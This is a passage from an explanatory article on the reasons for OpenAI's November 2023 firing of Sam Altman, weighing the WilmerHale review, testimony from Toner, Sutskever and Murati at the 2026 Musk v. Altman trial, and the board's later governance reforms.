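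In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its reasons, and that the board had acted because it lost trust in Altman. It found that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development", the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. This contradicts the magazine's account on both safety and speed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust".

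OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion. The committee was part of a board formed when Altman returned, and customers would worry far more about a reckless chief executive than about a quarrel with departed directors. Nobody outside the company can check the summary against the full report. Still, it was awkward for Altman that WilmerHale accepted the previous board's explanation as sincere. The firm said his conduct "did not mandate removal" but did not say whether he had misled anyone.

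### Toner's account

Helen Toner gave the first detailed account by a director on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She wasn't under oath, and she was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat. According to Fortune (2024), she said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. He could always explain away a single incident, so the directors were slow to act. Gizmodo quotes her as saying that all four directors who fired him eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

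Helen Toner's best-known example was that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair point about how the launch looked at the time, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the board.

She also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest without disclosing that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, put the fund at $175 million and reported Altman's reply that he did not benefit from it. Even if he made nothing from the fund, the directors needed to know he owned it to judge whether he was independent.

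Toner's other charges concerned safety procedures, discussed below, and her own place on the board. In October 2023 she co-wrote a research paper that seemed to criticise OpenAI and praise Anthropic. She said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. A person familiar with the board's discussions told the New Yorker that some directors compared accounts and felt Altman had falsely portrayed them as supporting her removal.

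The dispute over Toner's seat concerned both honesty and control. Her departure would have left only two outside directors on a board with three insiders. The commentary *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* argued that if Altman had lied to change the board's membership, the board had to act. A board can't supervise a chief executive who chooses its members by deceiving them. But Sutskever also objected to Toner's paper. He later testified that he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he too had supported her removal.

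When PYMNTS asked OpenAI about the interview, the company pointed to an existing statement in which Taylor cited WilmerHale's findings and said he was disappointed that Toner was revisiting the matter. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever explained his part under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a competitor, xAI. The excerpts in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong, show that Sutskever did much more than deliver the news on the video call.

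Before the firing, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. It opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He had considered it for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

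One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. Of the four directors' votes, D'Angelo's is the hardest to explain by concerns about safety, and it makes more sense if he was worried about whether he could rely on Altman.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her time exposing a serious weakness in the memo, its reliance on secondhand claims. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati. Sutskever had repeated her claim, which she attributed to Lightcap, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had not asked Lightcap about it. He had also repeated her claim that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, without asking Brockman. He had not spoken to several other people named in the memo either. Asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned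 "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. In one episode from the memo, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Pachocki, his eventual successor, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever regarded this as lying, though another manager might have called it avoiding a difficult conversation.

Sutskever had a financial reason to favor OpenAI. He still owned part of the company and believed it was probably paying his lawyers. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that at the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion. His evidence against Altman is therefore more credible than it would be from someone who stood to gain from OpenAI's defeat.

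### The trial

Musk v. Altman reached a federal court in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission, so his lawyers had strong reason to present Altman as dishonest. They drew on the people who had worked with him in 2023.

Murati's evidence matters most because much of Sutskever's had come from her. In a sworn video deposition, which the court watched on 6 May, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board's pre-release review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), published by Futurism, reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

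Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person". Her account calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, so she had not always opposed him.

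In recorded testimony played the next day, Tasha McCauley, who had said little in public, blamed Altman for a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Both women were again defending their own votes, but this time under penalty of perjury.

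Sutskever appeared in person on 11 May and stood by the memo. He told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", Reuters reported. He said he had signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Altman testified the same week that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, and had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers used the evidence of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman may well be right about Musk, but Musk's motives have little bearing on what those three saw in 2023. None of them was Musk's ally, and WIRED reported that Sutskever defended OpenAI on the stand.

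### Was safety the motive?

Several witnesses connected safety and trust, which WilmerHale's summary treats as separate matters. Toner, for example, complained in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which left the directors unable to tell how well those processes worked.

The dispute stemmed from specific incidents. According to DeepLearning.AI, Toner discovered that a safety committee had approved only one of the releases Altman had described as approved. Altman also did not tell the directors about a Microsoft trial of GPT-4 in India, which the committee had not authorised. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called the Indian release one of the red flags that led to the firing.

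Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model in Murati's story as GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman had announced at the developer conference that month. Sutskever's memo lists the same matter under the heading of lying, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed that. Murati had made sure the review took place, according to an article from The Verge that TechYes (2026) reposted. So OpenAI did not release an unreviewed model in this case, but Altman's word about a safety check had still been unreliable.

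Two other witnesses connected trust to the dangers of more powerful AI. McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted that they had meaningful oversight of the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

WilmerHale's finding could still be literally true. The directors may have had no concerns about any particular product but thought that Altman's dishonesty would become dangerous as the technology improved. This explanation differs from the magazine's, because a board that wanted to slow OpenAI down would have had reason to fire even an honest chief executive who disagreed. The directors' published testimony is about whether they could believe Altman, and none is reported as saying they fired him to slow development.

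One episode fits the safety explanation better. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that none of the others opposed it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so the discussion could suggest that safety motivated the outside directors. But they were also desperate for someone to run the company, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, which is hard to reconcile with the magazine's picture of him as the leader of a safety faction, since a merger would have put that faction in charge.

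### A badly run board, or a powerless one?

Altman had often cited the board's power over him as a reassurance. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that the board turned out not to be able to. The fault may lie with these particular directors or with the arrangement itself, and the difference matters for any company that promises to let a charity restrain it.

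The directors made mistakes. WilmerHale found that they acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He also misjudged the employees he worked with every day, expecting them not to "feel strongly either way" about losing Altman. The directors still wouldn't explain themselves after the staff objected. DeepLearning.AI reported that at one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to leave unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes.

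The board's structure partly explains the haste, though. A proper inquiry would have alerted Altman, who was already trying to remove Toner. Without her, the majority against him would have shrunk to three against two, and a replacement friendly to Altman would have produced a tie. The directors would therefore have risked losing their power to act if they had taken the time to act fairly.

Better preparation might have kept Murati on the board's side and prevented the worst of Monday. Publishing the evidence probably would not have been enough, since Murati and Sutskever knew it better than anyone and both signed the letter asking for Altman back. According to a trial report on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the jury that she had supported his return because the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about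 safety. Employees could want Altman back without trusting him if they believed that the company would collapse without him, and Microsoft's job offers made that believable.

Toner answered that the company's collapse could be acceptable. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the staff letter's remark about letting the company be destroyed came from her, and he recalled her putting it even more directly. Her view is a defensible reading of the charter, because the directors' duty was to humanity and not to the business. But it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and shares depended on the business, and even Sutskever thought it was wrong in the circumstances. WilmerHale accepted that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the board could not make anyone stay afterwards.

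OpenAI's reforms dealt mainly with the first kind of failure. In March 2024 it added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. It also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes should make a future inquiry more competent, and the hotline would give someone in Murati's position a better route than passing screenshots to a colleague. But Altman, the chief executive, rejoined the board on the same day as the new directors joined, just after it had declared its full confidence in him.

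The restructuring of October 2025 went further, turning OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The charity received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. On paper, it can still bring about Altman's dismissal. But nearly all the charity's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and investors' returns were no longer capped. By the time of the trial, the business was worth about $850 billion, according to WIRED, so staff and investors had even more to lose from another attempt to remove Altman.

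Musk's lawsuit might have tested this arrangement, but on 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (WMOT, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. Murray and Andhov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The jurors also made no finding about why the board fired Altman or whether he had lied to it, so the verdict did not disprove what the former directors said about him.

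### The magazine's later accounts

In December 2023, MIT Technology Review returned to Sutskever's work with an article on the superalignment team's first results. The article mentioned that the board had fired Altman and that he had returned, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Now we know what OpenAI’s superalignment team has been up to* (2023), but it focused on the research. Passages quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's In-House Initiative Explores Stopping an AI From Going Rogue* show that it reused Sutskever's September remark about working on the problem out of self-interest.

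The article appeared a week after OpenAI hired WilmerHale, too early to draw on the review, Toner's interview or any of the sworn evidence. No later revision of the 20 November explanation has turned up, either by Heaven or Heikkilä or in any trial coverage by the magazine.
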